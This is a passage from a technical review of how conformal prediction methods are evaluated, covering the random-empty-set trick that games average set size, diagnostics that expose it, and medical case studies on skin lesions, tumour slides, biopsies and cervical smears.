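| Classifier A | 5.00 | 5.10 | 4.90 |
| Classifier B | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.73 |

Classifier A puts the same four irrelevant labels into every set. Its sets are large, but raising the coverage adds few labels, so using random empty sets lowers its average set size. Classifier B is much better, but covering the last few per cent of true labels requires adding many labels, so using random empty sets raises its average.

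Because p = (1 − α)/(1 − α′), the condition can also be written as

S(α′)/(1 − α′) < S(α)/(1 − α).

Each side is the average set size divided by coverage. At the stricter miss rate, this ratio falls from 5.56 to 5.44 for classifier A and rises from 1.67 to 1.92 for classifier B.

Random empty sets can cut the average size by at most a fraction of 1 − p, which is less than α, because the stricter sets are never smaller than the ordinary ones. So if a new method shrinks sets by 30% at a 90% target, random empty sets can't be the whole explanation.

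Random empty sets also cannot bring the average size below that of sets built from the true probabilities at the same coverage. Those sets include the most probable labels first, so each further point of coverage requires at least as many labels as the point before, and the ratio of size to coverage never falls as the coverage target rises. Average size therefore still favours the ideal sets, as Vovk and colleagues proved. But benchmarks compare imperfect models, and among those, a model that outputs empty sets at random can have the best average size.

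For numerical outcomes, Min and colleagues prove that the trick always increases the average interval length if the model's errors are normally distributed. At a 90% coverage target, the ordinary interval is 3.29 standard deviations long, and the trick with p = 0.96 raises the average to 3.58.

### Tests on models with built-in errors

The trick works only if the model is wrong in a particular way, and Min and colleagues built several such models. In their synthetic test, the outcome is a linear function of two inputs plus noise that clusters around either +20 or −20, with equal probability. The fitted model assumes a single bell-shaped cluster, so it predicts a value halfway between the two, where almost no outcomes lie. An interval around that prediction must be long to reach the clusters, but once it does, a little extra length adds a lot of coverage.

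| α | p | Ordinary length | Length with the trick | Ordinary coverage | Coverage with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 22.89 | 22.61 | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 22.89 | 22.71 | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 21.89 | 21.26 | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 21.89 | 21.59 | 79.2% | 79.6% |

An interval that reaches both clusters must be about 40 units long, so these figures are presumably half-lengths. That doesn't affect the comparison.

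They then tested the trick on ten real regression datasets, adding a constant error to imitate a badly specified model. At a 90% target with p = 0.95, it shortened the average interval on nine of the ten. On bike-rental data, the average length fell from 20.46 to 19.59. With a constant error four times as large and p = 0.96, all ten averages fell. With the original errors, a version of the trick that used very short intervals instead of zero-length ones also lowered all ten averages, so banning empty sets would not be enough to stop it.

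For classification, Min and colleagues applied RAPS to ImageNet with nine pre-trained networks, again with a 90% target and p = 0.95. They added 40 to the raw outputs of some 300 of the 1,000 classes, which pushed those classes to the top of the ranking and produced sets of about 300 labels each. Randomly returning empty sets reduced the average size for every network, by between 2.3% and 4.3%, while coverage stayed at about 90%. For ResNet-50, the average fell from 302.1 labels to 290.3. The non-empty sets averaged about 306 labels (290.3 / 0.95), so the stricter target had added fewer than four labels per set.

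Min and colleagues argue that a single realistic case is enough to discredit the usual comparison by coverage and size. A constant error in a regression model is realistic, but a network that ranks 300 wrong classes above the correct one is much less so. On an undamaged ImageNet classifier, the trick would probably raise the average set size, as it does for classifier B.

They also computed the ten size measures of Vovk and colleagues for these networks. The trick improved seven of them, including average size and observed excess. It worsened fuzziness, observed fuzziness and the sum of p-values, which rose from 215.0 to 241.5 for ResNet-18. The sum of p-values adds up set sizes over every possible α. With p fixed at 0.95, the algorithm must return every label, 1,000 on ImageNet, whenever the coin lands heads and α is below 0.05. A developer who chose a different p for each α could avoid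 this increase.

### Full sets or empty ones

As p falls towards 1 − α, the stricter miss rate α′ falls to zero, and the set in step 3 grows until it contains every label. In the limit, the algorithm returns the full set with probability 1 − α and an empty set otherwise, which requires no model or calibration data. On ImageNet at a 90% target, its average size would be 900 labels, the same as with random scores.

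This full-or-empty predictor predates the trick. Vovk used it in 2012 to show that the first section's theorem on individual coverage cannot be strengthened, because the predictor includes each label with exactly the minimum probability the theorem allows. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, every method with individual coverage must be as useless as this predictor.

Barber and colleagues described the intermediate cases too. They wanted coverage of 1 − α in every sufficiently large subgroup. One way to get it is to take sets that miss at most a share cα of any such subgroup, where c is between 0 and 1, and to return them with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα) and an empty set otherwise. This is the Prejudicial Trick with α′ = cα. They dismissed the case c = 0, the full-or-empty predictor, as meaningless. But they had to account for the mixtures, because for some distributions a mixture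 gives shorter intervals than c = 1, which never returns an empty set at random. Their lower bound on interval length therefore takes the minimum over all values of c. Min and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, and add to it by using the mixture to challenge the way researchers compare methods.

### Checks that a coin toss can pass

Since the coin ignores the input and the label, the full-or-empty predictor has 90% coverage for every input and every class. Any check that looks for inputs or classes with poor coverage will find none. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* describes three such checks on inputs:

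- CovGap divides the inputs into groups and averages the distance between each group's coverage and the target.
- Worst-slab coverage searches many slices of the input space, each with at least a minimum share of the data, for the slice with the lowest coverage.
- The excess risk of the target coverage, from the previous section, uses a second classifier instead of groups or slices.

The trick can even improve the results of such checks. In data from a US survey of medical spending, the worst-covered group in one comparison had 75.5% coverage with the ordinary method and 81.8% with the trick. With p = 0.95, coverage among that group's non-empty intervals must have been about 86%. The stricter miss rate prevented more misses in this group than the random empty intervals caused.

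Checks based on set size are more likely to catch this problem, because every empty set is a miss. If the empty sets form their own group, size-stratified coverage for that group is 0%, which is 90 points below the target. But *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) defines the check with ranges of sizes, so empty sets may share a group with larger ones. If 40 empty sets are grouped with 600 singletons whose coverage is 95%, the group's coverage is 570/640, or 89.1%, which is close enough to the target to hide the problem.

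Size-based checks can also miss coverage errors. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics* includes a synthetic example in which all intervals have the same length, but coverage varies with the input and differs from the 90% target by 9.8 percentage points on average. Size-stratified coverage and two measures of statistical dependence between coverage and size showed almost none of this deviation. By contrast, the excess-risk estimate was 9.1 points. An evaluation therefore needs a check based on inputs as well as one based on sizes.

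The share of empty sets is even easier to report, and it gives readers a reason to check which inputs received them. An accurate classifier with a lenient target also produces empty sets, so their presence doesn't prove that the average size was gamed. Averaging over only the non-empty sets would raise classifier A's figure from 4.90 back to 5.10, whereas leaving out large sets would make a method look even better.

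### Interval stability

Min and colleagues propose a measure aimed directly at the coin. Run the algorithm many times on the same input with the same calibration set, compute the variance of the set sizes, and average this variance over the inputs:

interval stability = E[Var(#C(X) | X, calibration set)].

Despite the name, a high value means the sets are unstable. A deterministic method scores zero. For the trick, the value is p(1 − p) times the average squared size of the stricter sets. If all of classifier A's stricter sets were close to 5.1 in size, the value would be 0.96 × 0.04 × 5.1², or about 1.0.

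In the ImageNet tests, RAPS scored between 0.01 and 0.20, and RAPS with the trick scored about 12. The formula would give more than 4,000 for sets of 300 labels, so the published figures seem to use a different scale. The gap between the two methods is still as expected.

A high value shows that a method is random, but not that the randomness is a trick. Min and colleagues also tested localized conformal prediction, which divides each score by a learned estimate of how large the errors are near that input. They retrained this estimate for each run, and on a dataset of blog posts the method scored 1.41, higher than the 1.23 for the trick. Min and colleagues don't call this cheating, but they warn that a developer could retrain the estimate several times and report the run with the shortest intervals.

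Some methods are random by design. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) chooses at random among several candidate sets, and also offers a version without this randomness. That version includes a label if the candidates containing it have a combined selection probability of at least one half, but its guarantee allows twice as many misses. Applying the same majority rule to the Prejudicial Trick would remove the apparent reduction in average set size. With p = 0.96, every label in the stricter set appears 96% of the time, so the majority set is always the stricter set.

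The random number U in APS and RAPS affects set size much less than the trick's coin does. Once the threshold is fixed, changing U can add or remove only the lowest-ranked label in the set, so the size for one input varies by at most one and its variance cannot exceed 0.25. The set can still be empty. If the model gives one label a probability of 1, that label's APS score is U, so with a threshold of 0.9 the set is empty 10% of the time. But APS and RAPS use this randomness to bring coverage down to exactly the target.

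### Variation that the measure leaves out

Interval stability compares only sizes. A method that answered "cat" on one run and "dog" on the next would score zero.

A method can also score zero by making its random choices repeatable. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) presents a method whose set for a given input changes from run to run, and suggests fixing the random seed as one remedy. But if a developer fixed the seed of the Prejudicial Trick, or computed each coin toss from the input, 4% of inputs would still get empty sets for no good reason, and they would be the same inputs on every run.

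When inputs arrive in sequence, a method can return empty sets without using randomness. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a deliberately trivial baseline that returns full and empty sets in a fixed cycle. For a 90% target, nine of every ten sets are full and one is empty, so coverage is exactly 90% at the end of each cycle. Interval stability would not expose this baseline, because a second run on the same sequence gives the same sets, but the share of empty sets and size-stratified coverage would.

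The measure also holds the calibration set fixed, so it leaves out the ordinary variation between calibration samples. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) studies what happens when two analysts calibrate the same model on separate samples. If the scores are continuous, the two thresholds are never identical. The analysts' sets of possible next words differed in 45% of contexts for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and in 76% for the older GPT-2.

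A dishonest developer can exploit this by calibrating on 20 different samples and keeping the lowest threshold, which gives the smallest sets. With 1,000 calibration cases per sample and a 90% target, the true coverage would be about 88.2%, according to Papamichalis and colleagues' approximation. The shortfall comes from selecting among the calibrations, each of which was valid. Interval stability would be zero, because the chosen classifier is deterministic.

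Their remedy is to round every threshold up to the next point on a grid, whose position is set by a random seed that all analysts agree on in advance. Rounding up can only enlarge the sets, so the coverage guarantee still holds. If the grid is coarse enough that two calibrations disagree at most 1% of the time, then 20 calibrations produce more than one classifier with a probability of at most 19%, so the developer usually has only one classifier to report. A coarser grid makes agreement more likely but also makes the sets larger.

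## Skin lesions and tumour slides: coverage when there are few classes

A prediction set on ImageNet can contain from 0 to 1,000 labels. Many medical classifiers choose between only two labels, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", which leaves four possible sets: either label alone, both labels, or neither. A doctor can act on a set with one label, but a set with both contains no information. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested how useful the coverage guarantee is with so few classes.

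Mehrtens and colleagues used two image collections. HAM10K contains images of skin lesions from seven conditions, including melanoma and the nevus, or common mole. CAMELYON17 contains 50 tissue slides from five clinics, with the tumour regions marked. They cut the slides into small square patches and trained networks to recognise patches containing tumour tissue.

| | HAM10K | CAMELYON17 |
|---|---|---|
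| Labels | 7 | 2 |
| Network's first choice correct | 77.76% | 97.56% |
| Calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |

For each collection they trained five ResNet-34 networks and calibrated each one ten times, each time on a random sample of labelled images. They scored the labels with APS and averaged the results over the 50 calibrations.

Coverage matched the target on test images from the same sources. But on HAM10K, it was above the target for nevi and below it for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma. This is a problem for a clinic because missing a melanoma is far worse than missing a mole. Mehrtens and colleagues mention using a separate threshold for each class as a remedy, but doubt there would be enough calibration images for rare conditions. A condition that makes up 1% of the images would account for about five of the 500 calibration images, but a 90% target needs at least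 nine.

In the statistics blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica warns against dismissing all conformal methods because of how the simplest ones perform. The HAM10K result is evidence against using a single shared threshold, not against conformal prediction in general.

Mehrtens and colleagues trained the tumour networks on patches from three of the five clinics. On patches from the other two, coverage fell below the target, and recalibrating on 1,000 of the new patches restored it. Coverage also failed when they kept the original clinics and changed only the proportion of tumour patches. Unequal coverage between the classes explains this second failure. If coverage is 96% for one class and 84% for the other, overall coverage is 90% when the classes are equally common, but 86.4% when the second class is four times as common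 as the first.

### What 90% coverage allows with two labels

Cases A and B in this table are Mehrtens and colleagues' two examples of what a 90% target permits in a two-class problem. The other two rows show the useless model from the first section and a perfect model that returns an empty set 10% of the time.

| | Correct singletons | Wrong singletons | Both labels | Empty | Average size | Singleton accuracy |
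|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1.1 | 88.9% |
| Case B | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 1.9 | 0% |
| Useless model | 9% | 9% | 81% | 1% | 1.8 | 50% |
| Perfect model | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0.9 | 100% |

Singleton accuracy is the fraction of singletons that are correct, which is 80/90 in case A and 0/10 in case B. Every singleton in case B is wrong, but coverage is still 90% because the other sets contain both labels and therefore always include the correct one. Case B is unlikely across a whole dataset because the model would have to be confident only when it is wrong. A singleton accuracy of 50% is easier to produce, as the useless model shows.

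The general rule follows from counting the misses. With two labels, an empty set always misses and a two-label set never does, so every other miss is a wrong singleton:

miss rate = share of empty sets + share of singletons × singleton error rate.

Solving for the last term gives

singleton error rate = (miss rate − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) proves this identity with α as the miss rate. The identity gives 0.10/0.90, or 11.1%, for case A and (0.10 − 0.01)/0.18, or 50%, for the useless model.

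With two classes and no empty sets, the singleton error rate is α divided by the fraction of sets that are singletons, so it is never lower than α. A doctor who acts only on the singletons of a two-class method with 90% coverage therefore gets at most 90% accuracy, and usually less. On HAM10K, singletons had coverage above the target, which was possible because there are seven labels and some misses can occur in sets of two to six labels. With more than two labels, the right-hand side of the identity is only an upper limit on the singleton error rate.

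Average size also becomes more informative with two labels, because it equals 1 plus the share of two-label sets minus the share of empty ones. If no sets are empty,

singleton error rate = α / (2 − average size).

A reader who knows the coverage, the average set size and the share of empty sets can work out how often the definite answers are wrong, even if the report omits that figure.

The identity also gives an estimate of the error rate among singletons for new cases whose true labels are unknown. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans at α = 0.05 and gets 10 empty sets and 600 singletons. It should expect 50 misses. The empty sets account for 10 of them, so about 40 of the 600 singletons, or 6.7%, are wrong.

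This estimate assumes that the method's actual miss rate is α. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that the identity holds exactly if the method learns each case's true label before the next case arrives and breaks ties at random. If a method is calibrated only once, its miss rate depends on the calibration set. With 500 calibration cases and a 90% target, the miss rate typically differs from 10% by about 1.3 percentage points. If only a fifth of the sets are singletons, that difference shifts the singleton error rate by 6.7 points. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive corrected limits for methods calibrated once and note that earlier papers omitted the correction.

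Changing α does not always produce as many single-label sets as the user wants. In a test on chemical data, a simple nearest-neighbour method returned a single label for at most about 40% of cases at any α. At small α most of the other sets contain both labels, and at large α more of them are empty.

### Counting categories instead of labels

A decision may depend on only two categories even when the classifier has seven classes. Mehrtens and colleagues consider the distinction between benign and malignant conditions the most relevant one for treatment. When they replaced each HAM10K label with one of these two categories, most prediction sets contained both. In such cases, the number of labels in a set is a poor guide to how useful it is, as these invented examples show.

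| Prediction set | Labels | Categories | What it says about treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| nevus, melanoma | 2 | 2 | nothing |
| nevus, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma | 3 | 1 | benign |
| melanoma, basal cell carcinoma | 2 | 1 | malignant |

A prediction set that mixes benign and malignant labels can be smaller than one whose labels are all benign or all malignant. The mixed set then scores better on average size, although only the larger set settles whether the lesion is malignant. A report should therefore group the labels by the decision they lead to, and give the average number of groups per set and the share of sets with only one group.

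The developer can group the labels before or after calibration. Grouping afterwards can raise coverage but cannot lower it, because a set that contains the true label also contains its category. Coverage rises when a set omits the true label but includes another from the same category, such as basal cell carcinoma when the lesion is a melanoma. However, the sets may be larger than the decision requires.

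Grouping beforehand means adding the probabilities of the labels in each category and calibrating a two-class method on the sums. The coverage target then applies to the category, and the two-class identity gives the error rate of the definite answers. Grouping can leave fewer mixed sets, but not always, because the wrong category's probability also grows when its labels are summed. Grouping also hides which disease the model predicts, so it suits only decisions that don't depend on the exact diagnosis.

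The right grouping depends on what the clinic does with an uncertain case. If it takes a tissue sample whenever melanoma is possible, "nevus, melanoma" leads to the same action as "melanoma" alone. The useful sets are then those that rule out every malignant condition, and the figure to check is how often those sets are wrong.

### Acting only on the singletons

Some medical studies use singletons as the classifier's answers and send all other cases to a person. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, did this with prostate biopsies. They set a coverage target of 99.9% for telling cancer from benign tissue and tested the method on 794 biopsies from the laboratory that supplied the training data. The method produced 618 correct singletons, one incorrect singleton and 175 two-label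 sets. The same network without conformal prediction made 14 errors.

One error in 619 definite answers is a very good result, although it is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.9%. The coverage guarantee may not have produced this result. The standard method needs at least 999 calibration cases for a 99.9% target. With the 837 that Olsson and colleagues list, it would have returned both labels for every biopsy, so they must have used a variant, perhaps one that breaks ties at random.

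Olsson and colleagues also tested 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, such as benign growths that resemble cancer. The network alone made 44 errors. Conformal prediction flagged 143 cases and left three errors, which they report as 2%. If the flagged cases include every prediction set without exactly one label, only 36 definite answers remain, and three errors in 36 is about 8%. Flagging so many of these biopsies was a good result, but a pathologist who relies on the unflagged ones needs the error rate among those.

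Mehrtens and colleagues list this study among those that misuse conformal prediction. They argue that singletons are often more accurate than other predictions, but only because the network is more accurate when it is more confident. For example, with LAC and two labels, if no sets are empty, a set is a singleton exactly when the network's higher probability exceeds a cut-off. Conformal prediction only chooses that cut-off, and does so to control the misses among all cases, including cases the doctor never acts on.

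The problem also occurs with more than two labels and with prediction sets larger than singletons. Suppose a method with 90% coverage processes 1,000 cases and returns the full set for 400 of them. An analyst who discards these as uninformative keeps all 100 misses but only 600 cases, so the miss rate rises to 16.7%.

Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, measured the effect on small photographs of birds, cats and dogs. They used 5,000 calibration images, 1,000 test images and α = 0.1, and repeated the experiment 100 times. When they kept only the informative sets from ordinary conformal prediction, roughly 15% of those sets were wrong, compared with the 10% target. The result was similar whether "informative" meant excluding at least one animal or excluding birds in particular.

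### Selective classification

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification for users who want accurate, definite answers. The classifier outputs its most probable class if that class's probability is at least λ, and otherwise abstains. The user chooses λ so that the error rate among the accepted cases is at most α. Because λ is calculated from a random calibration sample, the user also accepts a small probability δ that the error rate exceeds α.

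Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to find λ:

1. For each candidate λ, count the accepted calibration cases and the errors among them.
2. From these counts, compute an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with probability 1 − δ.
3. Start at a high λ and lower it for as long as the upper limit stays at or below α.

The upper limit depends heavily on the number of accepted cases. With δ = 0.1, 50 accepted cases without an error only show that the true error rate is below 4.5%, while 500 such cases show that it is below 0.5%. A very strict λ can therefore weaken the guarantee by leaving too few accepted cases.

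Mehrtens and colleagues found that, on both collections, the guaranteed accuracy eventually dropped as the method rejected more images. Rejecting over 40% of the tumour patches brought further gains only with far more calibration data than the skin images needed. Increasing the calibration set from 1,000 to 10,000 patches made higher accuracy levels reachable.

The guarantee requires calibration cases and new cases to be independent draws from the same distribution. The network's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but if they fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, there may be no λ that meets the target. Like marginal coverage, the guarantee averages over classes, so if melanomas are rare, it can hold even when the classifier labels every accepted melanoma a nevus.

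Selective classification returns either a single diagnosis or no answer, so a doctor never gets a set such as "melanoma or basal cell carcinoma", even when it would be useful.

### Controlling errors among informative sets

Gazin and colleagues keep the sets and control the error rate among those that the analyst reports. The analyst first defines which sets count as informative, for example those with at most two labels or those that exclude "healthy". The false coverage rate (FCR) is the expected share of reported sets that miss the true label:

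FCR = E[number of reported sets that miss / max(1, number of reported sets)].

The InfoSP method processes m new cases together. For each case, it finds q, the smallest miss rate at which the ordinary conformal set would be informative. It then finds the largest ℓ for which the ℓ-th smallest q is at most αℓ/m. It reports the ℓ cases with the smallest q, with sets computed at the stricter miss rate αℓ/m.

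In an example with five patients and α = 0.2, the q values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.60. Ordinary conformal prediction would give the first four patients informative sets, because their values are below 0.2. InfoSP requires the fourth value to be at most 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.16, but it is 0.18. The third value, 0.10, is below its limit of 0.12, so InfoSP reports the first three patients, with sets computed at a miss rate of 0.12.

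The FCR is then at most α for any classifier, provided that the cases are exchangeable, the scores do not tie, and every subset of an informative set is also informative. For two labels, Gazin and colleagues derive the exact value under some conditions on the scores and sample sizes:

FCR = α × (1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹),

where p₀ is the probability that the classifier's first choice is wrong. If a tumour network is wrong on 2.44% of patches, as in the Mehrtens study, and there are about 1,000 calibration patches, the bracket is practically 1. With a 1% target, InfoSP would thus use almost all of the error it is allowed. On the animal photographs it also kept the FCR within the target. It reported fewer informative sets than ordinary conformal prediction did, which is the price of the correction.

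InfoSP can be too cautious when few cases are informative, because the factor ℓ/m then makes the miss rate very strict. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, address this with a method called OGInfoSP, which decides for each case whether to report a set and which one. It gives every informative set C the value

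w(C) × P(C) + μ × (P(C) − (1 − α)).

Here P(C) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that C contains the true label, w(C) is a weight that favours small sets, such as 1 divided by the number of labels in C, and μ is a penalty for unreliable sets. The method picks the set with the highest value and reports it if that value is positive.

For a patient with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three diagnoses and α = 0.1, the best single label has the value 0.5 − 0.4μ and the best pair has the value 0.4 − 0.1μ. The method reports the single label if μ is below 1/3, the pair if μ is between 1/3 and 4, and nothing if μ is above 4. The method estimates the share of wrong reports at each μ from the calibration cases and chooses the smallest μ for which this estimate is at most α.

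Solomon and colleagues prove that the FCR is at most α for independent cases from one distribution, if the set for each case never loses labels as μ rises. In simulations with ten classes, the FCR stayed at or just below the target. On photographs with ten classes, OGInfoSP reported considerably more useful sets than InfoSP, but it needed good probability estimates. When the task was to name a single animal and leave out all vehicles, it reported almost no useful sets until Solomon and colleagues used half the calibration images to correct the network's probabilities. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) presents another way to report more sets than InfoSP at the same error rate, by giving each case its own miss rate.

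The newer method has less advantage over InfoSP when there are few classes. The two performed about equally well in a test with three animal classes, where a set counted as informative if it excluded at least one class. With two labels, they are the same method.

Decision categories can also break the condition that sets only gain labels as μ rises. Solomon and colleagues motivate their work with patients who need more tests because their sets contain both "healthy" and "sick". A similar requirement for skin lesions would count a set as informative only if it doesn't mix benign and malignant diagnoses. If melanoma has a probability of 0.4, nevus 0.35 and benign keratosis 0.25, then with α = 0.1 the method picks "melanoma" when μ is below 0.5 and "nevus, benign keratosis" when it is higher. The second set doesn't contain the first, so the proof no longer applies. Solomon and colleagues give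 an example with the same numbers as a limitation. InfoSP's guarantee still holds, because every subset of an unmixed set is unmixed. Merging the labels into two categories before calibration also solves the problem, and OGInfoSP then becomes a form of selective classification.

Both methods need a batch of cases. Solomon and colleagues offer a version for patients who arrive one at a time, and it performed almost the same in their experiments. But for a single patient, it guarantees only that the probability of reporting a wrong set is at most α. A method that reported sets for 10% of patients and was wrong every time would meet that condition at α = 0.1. Selective classification gives a stronger guarantee to a clinic that reads one slide at a time, because it limits the error rate among accepted cases.

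## Cervical smears and spinal scans: sets compared with expert opinion

The measures so far assume that every case has one true label. In medicine, that label is often a majority vote among experts who disagree. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026) collected labels from four experts for each test image and compared the prediction sets with all the experts' labels.

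The images come from Pap smears, cell samples that laboratories check for early signs of cervical cancer. Hagos and colleagues scanned 301 smears from a hospital in rural Kenya and cut the scans into small square tiles. Each tile belongs to one of four classes: negative, low-grade lesion, high-grade lesion or artefact. The researchers trained three networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0) and calibrated each with LAC, APS and RAPS at four values of α. They tested the networks on 438 tiles. Coverage is the share of tiles whose prediction set contains the majority label.

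### Measures of agreement

Let C be the prediction set for a tile and E the set of different labels that the four experts gave it. Four standard measures compare the two:

- Precision = #(C ∩ E) / #C, the share of predicted labels that at least one expert chose
- Recall = #(C ∩ E) / #E, the share of the experts' labels that the prediction set contains
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2 × #(C ∩ E) / (#C + #E)
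- Jaccard coefficient = #(C ∩ E) / #(C ∪ E)

Suppose three experts call a tile negative and the fourth calls it low-grade.

| Prediction set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| negative, low-grade | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| negative, high-grade | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| negative, low-grade, high-grade | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
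| all four labels | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

All five sets contain the majority label, so they count equally toward coverage. Most of them have different F1 and Jaccard scores, but the singleton and the full set score the same on both.

These are the results for ResNet-50. An exact match means that C and E are identical.

| Target | Score | Coverage | Average size | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Exact matches |
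|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | LAC | 89% | 1.60 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 34% |
| 95% | APS | 94% | 2.08 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 95% | RAPS | 97% | 2.29 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 22% |
| 90% | LAC | 81% | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 90% | APS | 91% | 1.71 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 35% |
| 90% | RAPS | 92% | 1.71 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 34% |
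| 85% | LAC | 75% | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 35% |
| 85% | APS | 89% | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 34% |
| 85% | RAPS | 89% | 1.56 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 34% |
| 80% | LAC | 68% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 34% |
| 80% | APS | 86% | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 34% |
| 80% | RAPS | 89% | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 35% |

Coverage ranges from 68% to 97%, but F1 stays between 0.59 and 0.70. Larger sets contain more of the experts' labels, which raises recall, and more labels that no expert chose, which lowers precision. For a given tile, an extra label raises F1 on average only if the probability that an expert chose it is above #(C ∩ E) / (#C + #E), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.7, that threshold is 35%, and the labels that a stricter target adds seem to have probabilities close to it.

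The share of exact matches stays near a third for a similar reason. At the 80% target, most LAC sets contain one label, so they can match the experts only on tiles where all four agreed. Larger sets match some of the disputed tiles but no longer match some of the unanimous ones.

### How often would two panels agree?

The match rate was only one third, but the experts also disagreed with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.32, which Hagos and colleagues call fair agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

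If 60% of all experts would call a tile negative, 30% low-grade and 10% high-grade, a panel of four has a 52% chance of using exactly the labels "negative" and "low-grade", a 22% chance of using all three, and a 13% chance of using only "negative". A second panel of four would produce the same set only 34% of the time. Even a model that estimated the three percentages perfectly could match a panel's set at most 52% of the time.

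The experts' set also depends on how many experts there are. A four-person panel's set would include the label "high-grade" 34% of the time, while a twenty-person panel's would include it 88% of the time. Hagos and colleagues don't report how well one group of experts would match another, so there is no human figure to compare with the networks' one third.

### Does coverage overstate performance?

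Coverage measures whether a prediction set contains the true label, while F1 measures how closely the set matches the experts' labels. The singleton "negative" in the first table meets the coverage requirement but has an F1 of only 0.67. Hagos and colleagues conclude that coverage overestimates performance, partly because it exceeded F1 for every network, score and α, but conformal prediction was not designed to reproduce disagreement among experts.

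A narrower version of their conclusion holds. With RAPS at the 95% target, on average a third of the labels in a set were ones that none of the four experts had chosen. A doctor who knows that coverage is 97% may take every label in the set seriously, but neither coverage nor average set size shows how many are implausible.

They also compared set size with the number of different labels the experts gave, to see whether it reflects how ambiguous a tile is. The best result was 92.92%, for APS with ResNet-18. When the prediction set C and the expert label set E have the same size, precision, recall and F1 are identical. When the sizes differ, F1 is at most 0.225 below the midpoint of precision and recall, given four classes. This model averaged 0.72 for precision, 0.76 for recall and 0.69 for F1, which is about 0.05 below the midpoint, so the sizes must have differed on roughly a fifth of the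 tiles or more. The 92.92% therefore can't be the share of tiles with equal sizes, and probably comes from a looser comparison.

Set size was a poor indicator of unfamiliar images. When Hagos and colleagues added noise to the tiles, the sets grew only for ResNet-50. When they used images of bone marrow, which none of the networks had been trained to recognise, the sets grew only for EfficientNet-B0.

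### Why LAC fell short of its targets

With ResNet-50, LAC fell short of its target coverage by 6 points at α = 0.05 and by 12 points at α = 0.2. It also fell short with the other two networks. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) gives the distribution of measured coverage when it varies only by chance. With 1,441 calibration tiles and 438 test tiles, the standard deviation of that distribution is about 1.2 points at α = 0.05 and 2.2 points at α = 0.2, so the shortfalls look far too large to be chance.

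That calculation treats the tiles as independent, but the 438 test tiles come from only 25 slides. If the network handles one slide badly, it may miss many of that slide's tiles. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) warns that treating several coughs from one person as independent can likewise give misleading coverage. The true chance variation is therefore larger than the formula gives, though probably not large enough to explain a gap of 12 points.

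The calibration tiles probably resembled the training tiles too closely. Hagos and colleagues split a pool of 274 slides 70/30 into training and calibration sets, and took the test tiles from other slides. They write that no slide appears in more than one set, but the calibration set contains almost exactly 30% of the pool's tiles in every class, which would be hard to achieve by assigning whole slides. If they split individual tiles, the network had already trained on other tiles from the calibration slides, with the same patient and staining. It would then fit the calibration tiles better than tiles from new slides, and the threshold would be too strict.

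The class mix also differed, with high-grade lesions making up 3.6% of the calibration tiles (52 of 1,441) and 8.9% of the test tiles (39 of 438). But even if LAC missed as many tiles as possible in the classes that became more common, the new mix could lower coverage by only about 8 points, less than the shortfall at α = 0.2.

A third difference is in the labels. Hagos and colleagues kept only tiles on which at least two experts agreed. Across the whole collection, tiles had about three expert labels on average, and some probably had only two. A tile with two labels was kept only if both matched, whereas a test tile with four labels was kept if any two matched. The filter may therefore have removed more of the ambiguous tiles from the calibration set than from the test set.

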